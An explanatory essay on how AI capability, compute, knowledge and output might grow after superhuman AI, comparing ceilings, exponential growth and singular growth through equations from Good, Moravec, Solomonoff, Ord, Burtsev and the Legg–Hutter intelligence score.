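# Long-run growth after superhuman AI: fixed ceilings, steady exponential growth and growth without limit

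## The question and the basic patterns of growth

Artificial intelligence may come to exceed human ability in every kind of intellectual work, including the research that produces better AI systems. If it does, the abilities of AI systems, and the knowledge and goods they produce, might level off at a maximum, keep rising by the same percentage every year, or accelerate, with each advance bringing the next one sooner until something stops the process. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied these possibilities using a few growth equations, and much of their disagreement is about which equation fits.

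The question is what happens after the *transition*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human to clearly superhuman ability and takes over most research. When the transition will come is a separate question.

The case for acceleration goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

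Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but it doesn't establish what pattern that growth will follow. Suppose each machine builds a better successor, but each gain is half the size of the previous one. Starting from a level of 1, capability rises to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, always increasing but never reaching 2.

### Four quantities that may grow

"Progress" can refer to the growth of effective compute, capability, knowledge or economic output, and these need not share a fate.

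Effective compute is the easiest of them to measure. It is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so halving the calculations a program needs for the same job doubles effective compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply three yearly trends of the past decade: 1.5 times more computing power per dollar, 2.5 times more spending on hardware, and algorithms 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. A factor of ten is one *order of magnitude*, or about 3.3 doublings, so at this pace effective compute doubles every three to four months and grows ten-billion-fold in ten years. Ten years at this pace is far from assured, because spending on hardware would have to rise about 9,500-fold. If spending stayed flat, the other two trends would multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year.

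Capability, meaning what a system can do, has no natural unit, so claims about its growth are hard to interpret. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, used to calculate the odds of winning, and on that measure the same improvement is exponential. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a similar linear trend for AI in general, with the best score on its capabilities index rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Given a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute, this is very roughly 14 points per order of magnitude. Whether this is slow or fast growth depends on how much ability a point represents, which we cannot determine from the index.

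Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, considers a universe of finite complexity, with a limited number of useful facts to discover. The knowledge gained by human and artificial researchers would then approach a maximum, though other forms of value might still increase.

Economic output, the goods and services produced in a year, depends on knowledge and capability but also on materials, energy and time. An economy could still grow after scientific progress ended, by using existing knowledge to build more. A slow physical step in production could also limit output, even with highly intelligent machines.

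### Four patterns of growth

Let A stand for any of these quantities, dA/dt for the amount it gains per unit of time, and k for a constant that sets the pace of growth.

Under *linear* growth, dA/dt = k, and A gains the same amount every year. Under *exponential* growth, dA/dt = kA. The gain is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. In the simplest form of *hyperbolic* growth, dA/dt = kA², and the percentage rate rises in proportion to A. Under *logistic* growth, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling that A approaches but never passes. While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows, which gives the curve its S-shape.

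If A starts at 1, k is 0.1 per year and the logistic ceiling is 100, all four curves initially rise by about 0.1 a year before diverging.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | – | 6.95 |
| 50 | 6 | 148 | – | 60 |
| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | – | 99.6 |

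For the first decade the exponential and logistic columns stay within two per cent of each other, too close for any realistic measurement of AI progress to tell them apart. By year 50 the exponential column is more than twice the logistic one. The early part of a curve therefore gives little evidence of whether a ceiling exists.

The hyperbolic column reaches infinity in year 10 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter, and the infinite series adds up to ten. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a concrete example that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In this example, processor speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and AI systems running on those processors become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as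 fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. After four years, the speed has passed every finite level.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the squared term from the same idea. While humans do the engineering, the growth of AI is proportional to its current level A and to the engineer's intelligence, which is constant, so growth is exponential. Once AI does the engineering, A replaces the engineer's intelligence in the formula, and growth is proportional to A squared. In Kendiukhov's example, human intelligence starts at 100 times that of machines, and machine intelligence doubles every 18 months. Machines match humans after ten years, and their intelligence becomes infinite 2.16 years later. But the derivation keeps k constant, so an engineer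 of given ability achieves the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology already is. If ideas get harder to find, k falls as A rises, and the conclusion may fail.

One formula, the power law, covers a whole range of cases:

dA/dt = kA^q

The exponent q measures how strongly the growth of A depends on its current level. Growth is linear when q = 0, exponential when q = 1, and follows the hyperbola in the table when q = 2. Values between 0 and 1 give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. With q = 1/2, for example, A grows roughly as the square of time. For any value above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

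Small differences in q have little effect at first but a very large one later. With the table's starting values, exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give levels of 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87 after ten years. After a hundred years, the levels are 1,024, 22,026 and infinity.

Growth is called *super-exponential* if its percentage rate keeps rising, and *singular* if it reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. The two coincide in the power law, but other equations allow growth that eventually exceeds every exponential and still stays finite at every date. The power law has no ceiling at any value of q. Logistic growth requires subtracting an extra term, so a forecaster who uses the power law alone has ruled out a ceiling before looking at any data.

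### Growth without a ceiling and fast growth

"Unbounded" means that a quantity has no final level. It is easy to hear the word as "fast", but the two properties are independent.

Under the power law with q = −1, every advance makes the next one harder. With the same starting values, A reaches only 4.6 after a century and takes about 50,000 years to pass 100, but it eventually passes every level. The logistic curve in the table reaches 99.6 within a century but never gets to 100. Ord lists a still slower case, dA/dt = e^(−A), in which A grows like the logarithm of time. Each further unit eventually takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before, but A still grows without limit.

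Growth can also be fast and still have a ceiling. If k in the logistic equation is made a hundred times larger, the century of growth fits into one year, but the ceiling is still 100. Ord makes a related point about risk. If automated research only made human progress run ten times faster, society would face a decade of change every year, even though the shape of the curve would stay the same.

The distinction helps in interpreting evidence from AI companies. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. As quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *Confronting the Limits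 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have little means of checking the estimate. Even if the pace did double, that is consistent with all four patterns, because even linear growth can become faster and remain linear.

Many of the sceptics' arguments are also about speed. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI improves AI research but denies that a fast takeoff follows. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists further objections: AI can so far automate only short stretches of the research process, returns to research diminish, and faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. These are reasons to doubt an imminent explosion, but they do not show that progress will ever stop, since growth can continue indefinitely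 even with diminishing returns.

### Singularities and the literal infinity

Writers on AI often call any very rapid change "the singularity", which has blurred the question. In mathematics, a singularity of the kind in the hyperbolic column is a date at which a quantity becomes infinite. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking more loosely of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and described the aftermath as "an exponential runaway", though an exponential is finite at every date. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) noted that the analogy with mathematics did not require anything to become infinite.

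Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One is the midpoint of a logistic curve, when growth begins to slow. Another is infinite progress in finite time, though Sandberg found few if any people who thought it plausible. Sandberg argued that confusion among these meanings leads critics to assume that every account of a singularity predicts an infinity, and to dismiss them all as unphysical.

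Few people who use the singular equations believe that growth will actually reach infinity, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field does. Chalmers explains that speed and intelligence cannot double forever under relativity and quantum mechanics, or even in a classical universe with finite energy. Some measures could become infinite without breaking physical limits. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making any. The same change would appear as a success rate reaching 100%.

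Some growth theorists have rejected such equations outright because knowledge cannot become infinite. Sandberg discusses a paper that sets two conditions for a plausible model: knowledge must never become infinite in finite time, and, traced backwards, it must approach zero without reaching it at any finite date. In the power law, exponents above 1 fail the first condition and exponents below 1 fail the second, so only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both. Sandberg replies, convincingly, that these conditions assume one equation must hold for all time, whereas a model can describe a limited period well and then be replaced by another. According to Kendiukhov, for example, world population followed a hyperbola for a long stretch of history but departed from it around 1970.

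The dispute is therefore about where growth stops, if it does, and how it slows before then. Kendiukhov regards the physical limits as so remote that a model of AI development can ignore them. Chalmers thinks human minds are probably not close to them. Ord allows that an explosion might stall much earlier, because of a lack of training data or because a particular kind of chip or algorithm can't be improved further. Knowing the date of a predicted singularity barely helps to choose between these views. On the hyperbola in the table, A passes 1,000 less than four days before it passes 1,000,000. Ceilings at those two heights would therefore produce nearly the same history until the last week, but final values of A that differ by a factor of 1,000.

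## What separates a ceiling, a constant growth rate and runaway growth

In the power law, growth turns singular as soon as the exponent passes 1. That border is a feature of the formula, and AI progress need not follow a power of A at all. Ord works with a more general equation,

dA/dt = f(A)

in which f can be any rule that converts the current level of A into a rate of growth. Some rules lead to a ceiling, some to growth that continues for ever but stays finite at every date, and some to infinity at a finite date.

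### The blow-up condition

When A is growing by f(A) units a year, a small further gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up the time for every small gain, from the starting level A₀ to infinity, gives the date of the singularity, t*:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges, A becomes infinite at that date. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. If the integral diverges, A still eventually passes every level, but no date exists by which it has passed them all. The calculation assumes that f stays above zero at every level, and if f falls to zero at some level, that level is a ceiling.

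In the previous section's hyperbola, where f(A) = 0.1A², climbing from 1 to a level A takes 10(1 − 1/A) years, which never exceeds ten. In the exponential, where f(A) = 0.1A, the same climb takes 10 ln A years. Each further doubling takes another 6.9 years, so the total has no limit. An exponent just above 1 also satisfies the blow-up condition, but with an exponent of 1.01 and the same coefficient and starting level, A becomes infinite only after a thousand years.

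Ord's example of super-exponential growth without a singularity is f(A) = A log A. The integral of 1/f(A) is log(log A), which grows extremely slowly but has no limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), a *double exponential*, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. If A starts at 2.72 and the equation includes the usual factor of 0.1 per year, A is about 15 after ten years, 1,600 after twenty, and a 65-digit number after fifty. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

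The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the border between exponential and runaway growth by experimenting with equations. In these models computers do research, so world knowledge grows at a rate set by total computing power. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec had expected knowledge to stay finite between these two cases, and was surprised to find that the singularity begins somewhere between them.

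Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) locates the border more precisely. Growth at the rate A(1 + log A) is a double exponential with no singularity, but squaring the logarithmic factor produces one. Multiplying the original rate by a log(log A) factor instead gives a triple exponential, again with no singularity unless that last factor has an exponent above 1. The pattern repeats with each added logarithm. The threshold growth rate is therefore roughly A × log A × log(log A) and so on, which rises only slightly faster than in proportion to A.

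The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred A log A. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he argued that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value to n users grows as n log n. Ord offers a similar justification based on AI researchers. If each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, A, because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A.

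Kurzweil also favoured this form because infinite information seemed impossible. Sandberg rejects much the same objection to singular equations, and also criticises an earlier Kurzweil model, which produces a double exponential because computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of how knowledge changes. If those resources rose with even a small power of knowledge, the model would have a singularity. In continuous equations, then, growth that is faster than exponential but not singular requires a rather exact balance. Ord grants that duplicated research, or ideas that become harder to find, could easily upset that balance.

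### Improvement in rounds

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, a better training method that an AI system discovers doesn't help later research until a successor system uses it. Ord compares this with a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the howl of feedback rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well, but in AI research a step may last months or years.

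Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation with one for successive rounds of improvement, in which the level after the next round equals the present level plus f of the present level. If f(A) = A² and the starting level is 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. They grow extremely fast but stay finite. The continuous equation with the same rule reaches infinity at time 1, when the version in rounds has reached only 2. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur, however steeply the gains rise.

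The remaining possibility is that the rounds get shorter. Ord uses the term *generation time* for the time needed to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI, and proves a theorem about it. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds fit before a finite date and carry A past every level.

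Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose round n takes 1/n of a year. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no finite total, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Singular growth can also be slow for most of its history. Suppose instead that round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years and the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity. Ten years before it, after some 10^100 rounds, A has gained only about 231.

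A shrinking doubling time is poor evidence of an approaching singularity, because doubling time depends on both how long each round takes and how much it multiplies A. A one-second round that doubles A gives the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. If rounds of fixed length multiply A by ever larger factors, the doubling time falls towards zero, but A remains finite at every date.

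A *floor* on generation time, meaning a minimum length for a round, rules out a singularity for the same reason. Growth at the floor depends on the gain from each round. If every round adds the same amount, A rises in a straight line. If every round raises A by the same percentage, growth is exponential. If the percentage gain itself keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches a singularity. Ord considers a constant percentage quite plausible, but that is a judgement and does not follow from the theorem.

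### A worked example with a floor and a ceiling

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote down one of the first models of this loop. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The equations are

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = bc

where R is the yearly spending on machines. The constant b is set so that, with a community of fixed size, computing power per dollar doubles every four years. Machines enlarge the community, the larger community makes computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more machines.

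At R = 1, a year's spending at the initial price would add machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that growth would become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore increases the time to the singularity less than fivefold. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He still thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within about 11 years.

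Ord uses the simpler version described earlier, in which A doubles in two years, then one year, then six months and so on, reaching infinity after four years. Generation time and doubling time are the same in this version because every round doubles A.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so A reaches 32 times its starting level after 46.5 months. Without the limit, the next doubling would take about three weeks. Instead, it and every later doubling take a month, so growth stops accelerating and becomes steadily exponential.

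The height of the floor makes a large difference to what follows:

| Shortest possible round | Steady growth begins after | Level at that point | A passes 1,000,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | never | – | 48.0 months |
| One day | 48.0 months | 1,024 | 48.3 months |
| One month | 46.5 months | 32 | 61.4 months |
| Six months | 36 months | 4 | 143.6 months |

Without a floor, A passes a million about two minutes before it becomes infinite. A floor of one day delays A from reaching a million by just over a week, and a floor of six months delays it by about eight years.

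Monthly doubling would continue forever, so to model a ceiling, Ord subtracts a damping term from the growth equation, giving dA/dt = f(A) − g(A). The damping term g is negligible at first, but it rises faster than f, and growth stops when the two are equal. Logistic growth is a familiar example. The damping could come from shrinking room for improvement as a system nears perfection. It could also come from the difficulty of managing an ever larger and more complex system, which might stop progress far short of perfection.

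Suppose the ceiling in the example is a million times the starting level. Growth at full speed would reach it in month 62, about 15 months after steady doubling began. With logistic damping, A is at half the ceiling by month 62 and reaches 99% of it in month 69. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold adds only ten doublings, or ten months.

Ord combines these pieces into four phases, numbered 0 to 3. In phase 0, human researchers drive exponential growth at a human pace. In phase 1, AI systems take over more of the research and shorten the generation time towards machine speed, so the growth rate rises. In phase 2, the generation time has reached its floor, and growth is again exponential but much faster. In phase 3, damping flattens the curve into a plateau. The worked example starts in phase 1, which takes up nearly four of the example's roughly six years. In Ord's phase 1, unlike in the example,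 the growth rate rises more and more slowly as it approaches its maximum, so any simple super-exponential curve fits only the earlier part of the phase.

### A runaway phase that ends near a frontier

Acceleration can also end because research becomes harder, even if each round takes the same time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models capability x as it approaches a frontier X, the most that the current research paradigm can achieve. It measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. Research productivity is the product of three factors: a baseline rate, a term (1 − x/X)^β that shrinks to zero at the frontier, and a feedback term that grows exponentially with the capability AI had a fixed time earlier. Without the frontier and this delay, the equation would satisfy the blow-up condition.

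Burtsev defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a measures how strongly a gain in capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, integration and deployment in a successor system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if R is above 1, but its effects fade if R is below 1. Near the frontier, σ rises without limit while a stays finite, so R must eventually fall below 1, ending the runaway phase.

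While this phase lasts, a small lead can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however much research a laboratory does. A cycle lasts τ, the delay before an improvement raises research productivity, so the lead's growth rate is at most ln(R)/τ. If R is 2 and τ is half a year, the lead can at most quadruple in a year. Only shorter cycles or stronger feedback can raise this limit.

Burtsev runs the model with the frontier at 1, human-level AI at 0.5 and far superhuman AI at 0.8:

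| Feedback strength a | Years to human level | Years to far superhuman level | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The frontier is the same in every row, but the time between the two levels shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. At a = 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, so there is no runaway phase, but feedback still causes the higher level to be reached 22 years sooner. At a = 15, amplification continues until about 87% of the way to the frontier, which is past both levels.

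The dates depend on the parameters Burtsev chose. The baseline rate comes from surveys in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050, and no measurements yet constrain the parameter a. Burtsev also assumes the frontier, so the model is not evidence that one exists. But the model shows that growth can run away and still reach a ceiling later, so observing a runaway phase would be poor evidence against a ceiling.

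Burtsev stresses that the frontier may move. A new architecture or scientific insight could raise X and start another runaway phase, so progress might come in bursts separated by slower periods. An endless series of breakthroughs would give growth without a final ceiling, but the growth would be singular only if the breakthroughs came at ever shorter intervals. Sandberg describes a model of city growth with this structure, in which each innovation postpones a collapse from lack of resources, but the next must come sooner. The model reaches infinity only if sufficiently powerful innovations keep coming at an accelerating rate. A minimum time between innovations would prevent this, just as a minimum generation time does.

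### Whether generation time must have a floor

The argument against singular growth depends on the claim that generation time cannot shrink to zero. Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute, because every calculation takes some time and a new system must exist before it can contribute to research.

Ord also makes a practical argument, which is that the fastest loops for improving AI affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. A loop can take decades for a new method of making chips, months for a better way to train a model, or seconds for a better *scaffold*, the software around a model that organises its work. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord also considers a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in which AI systems repeatedly shorten the training time of their successors. Each generation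 would then take less time than the last, but none of the three expects this to continue indefinitely.

The wait between making an improvement and benefiting from it matters more than whether research proceeds in separate rounds. A laboratory runs many projects at once, so improvements arrive almost continuously. Ord notes that a continuous equation in which growth depends on the level of A a fixed time earlier also has no singularity. Running more projects side by side may increase the gain from each cycle, but it doesn't by itself remove the wait.

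A more serious objection is that AI systems might be able to make large, lasting improvements to themselves while running, which would move much of the work that now requires months of training into a far shorter loop. Ord's view that short loops soon run out of gains fits scaffolds well, but it is less secure for a system that can rewrite everything about itself. Loop time would still have a floor, though perhaps one of minutes or seconds. In the table for Solomonoff's example, A rises a thousandfold before acceleration stops, even with a floor of one day. A floor rules out the infinity, but the amount of acceleration that comes first depends on how low the floor is, which nobody has measured.

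Limits on power and data transfer can also exclude a singularity. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use the same integral as Ord, known in mathematics from the Osgood condition. They treat improvement as the rate at which a facility can process information multiplied by the capability gained per unit of processing. Electricity, cooling and memory bandwidth cap the processing rate. If the gain per unit of processing rises no faster than in proportion to capability, a singularity is impossible. If the gain rises faster, for instance with the square of capability, a cap on power alone does not exclude one in their equations. Anyone who argues that finite electricity means finite growth therefore also needs an assumption about how efficiently very capable systems would use it.

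### Why a finite record cannot settle the question

The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, but observers can see f only at levels AI has already reached. Suppose A has grown hyperbolically from 1 to 1,000. If f stays proportional to A², a singularity follows. If f instead becomes proportional to A, growth is exponential from then on. If f falls to zero at A = 2,000, there is a ceiling. The record up to 1,000 is identical in all three cases, so it cannot show which one will follow. Past rounds cannot settle the question under the theorem about rounds either, because that theorem concerns the sums of infinitely many generation times and gains.

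Ord gives an example of how past growth can be misread. Suppose some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Anyone who assumes a power law will conclude that growth is hyperbolic and a singularity is coming. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which accelerates forever without ever becoming infinite.

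Runaway growth can also be mistaken for steady exponential growth. In Moravec's most realistic model, humans work at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. Computer speed follows an exponential at first but ends in a singularity. If speed initially doubles every 18 months, then six and a half years before the singularity computers are only about 5% faster than the simple exponential predicts. Two years before it, they are about 66% faster. With noisy data, the difference could be detected only when little time remained.

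Kendiukhov shows algebraically that for any assumed link between an engineer's intelligence and the growth of AI, some value of the constant k reproduces today's growth rate, so the current trend isn't enough to identify the link. Kendiukhov hopes that the change from exponential to hyperbolic growth will be gradual enough to observe before AI matches human engineers. Observers could then see that growth was accelerating, but not how long the acceleration would last.

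Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose using a moving window of data to estimate the *elasticity* of improvement, which is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. In a power law, this equals the exponent q. If the elasticity is clearly above 1 and no physical limit is binding, they count this as evidence for the singular regime. If the test does not find it above 1, and their estimated bound on growth also rules out a singularity, they regard the absence of a singularity as certified.

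That certificate goes further than the test supports, because failing to find an elasticity above 1 does not establish that the elasticity is 1 or less. A short or noisy series will often fail to reveal a real effect. By their own formula, detecting an excess over 1 that is half as large takes four times as many observations. Their bound has to hold at all future levels of capability, but they fit it only to the levels observed so far. The estimate also depends on the scale used to measure capability. The procedure can show whether feedback has been strong or weak over the observed range, but applying the result outside that range is extrapolation.

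In Burtsev's model, amplification is very slow when the reproduction number first passes 1, so a runaway phase looks like ordinary progress when it begins. Rapid progress may also result from more money and computing power while the reproduction number is still below 1. Burtsev would therefore measure how much each improvement helps to produce the next, how much of the benefit reaches successor systems, and how quickly research is getting harder, rather than rely on the slope of benchmark scores.

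Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, but would also look at whether it is rising or falling. Ord's main practical proposal is that AI companies should report their generation times, especially for the two longest stages of training. These are the initial training on large amounts of data and the later stage in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers. The reports would show whether the rounds are getting shorter and which stage is holding them up, which would give an early indication of where the floor might be. They could not reveal a distant ceiling.

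## Whether intelligence itself has a maximum

The nature of intelligence might impose a ceiling on AI capability. If there is a best possible way to reason, no research can improve on it. But whether capability has a ceiling can also depend on the scale used to measure it.

### The same progress on different scales

On the Elo scale for chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

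| Years elapsed | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The table's three columns describe the same program, but each shows a different pattern of growth. Two show the linear and exponential growth familiar from chess ratings. The third shows the share of games won, which follows the logistic equation exactly, with a ceiling of 100%.

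Some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. The Elo lead and the odds are similar, because the lead is a logarithm of the odds. The share of games won is not similar to either, because it cannot exceed 100%.

Similar measures always give the same date for a singularity. If a quantity becomes infinite in year 10, so does its logarithm, although the logarithm grows much more slowly before then. When the quantity has reached a million, its natural logarithm is only about 14. But similar measures can differ on whether growth is accelerating. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line, which does not accelerate. Whether AI progress is accelerating therefore depends on the scale, so any claim that it is needs to specify one.

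If two measures are not similar, one can become infinite while the other stays finite, as in Ord's example of the average time between mistakes. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. Reliability then rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten years. The average number of tasks per mistake is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. These are the values of the hyperbola in the first section, multiplied by ten.

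Physicists call an infinity of this kind a *coordinate singularity*, because a better choice of coordinates removes it. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to show that it was an artefact of the coordinates.

The same caution applies to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test. The system might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Unlimited effective compute might also leave gaps in what a system can do, especially in fields where there is no clear way to rate an answer.

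### A score with a maximum

A general maximum requires a measure that covers every ability at once. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared many definitions from psychology and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula, now usually called the Legg–Hutter score, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

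Here π is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more. This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions bring reward would score higher.

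Legg and Hutter's score cannot exceed 1. The total reward from each environment is at most 1, and the weights add up to at most 1 because the coding scheme does not allow one program to be the beginning of another. Legg and Hutter capped the rewards because rewards that continue for ever can add up to infinity. The usual remedy is to count later rewards for less, but if each step counts 5% less than the one before, the agent effectively plans only about 20 steps ahead, which is too few for some tasks. A cap on total reward avoids having to choose a horizon. The score's ceiling therefore follows from its definition and is not evidence about how much real minds could improve.

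AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as in the formula. After each observation it revises the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence. It takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It explores whenever it expects the knowledge gained to add more reward later than it gives up by exploring, and it stops exploring when it is sure enough about its environment.

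No computer can run AIXI. Finding K(μ) requires searching for the shortest program with a given output, but some candidate programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would take far too much calculation. The score is uncomputable for the same reason K is, so nobody can calculate it for humans or present AI systems.

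AIXI is also optimal only on average. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins each note only by saying yes, so an intelligent player soon says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed that yes wins the money might survive.

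*From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the end point of a continuum of machine intelligence. Human-level AI, near the start, roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI lies beyond that level, and ever stronger systems can approach it but never reach it. The report uses AIXI as an upper bound on superintelligence because extrapolation from today's systems quickly becomes unreliable, but it does not calculate scores.

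Genewein and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the theory. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so the original version cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. A recent extension addresses this. Performance averaged over all computable worlds may also be a poor guide to performance in ours. K also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which theorists usually ignore, but a change of 20 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so the choice of language could change which of two real systems ranks higher.

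### What an ideal reasoner still could not do

*Universal Intelligence* also contains a simple example of perfect play. Someone tosses two fair coins, and a player guesses the number of heads. The best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. No amount of intelligence improves on this, because nothing the player can observe helps predict the next toss.

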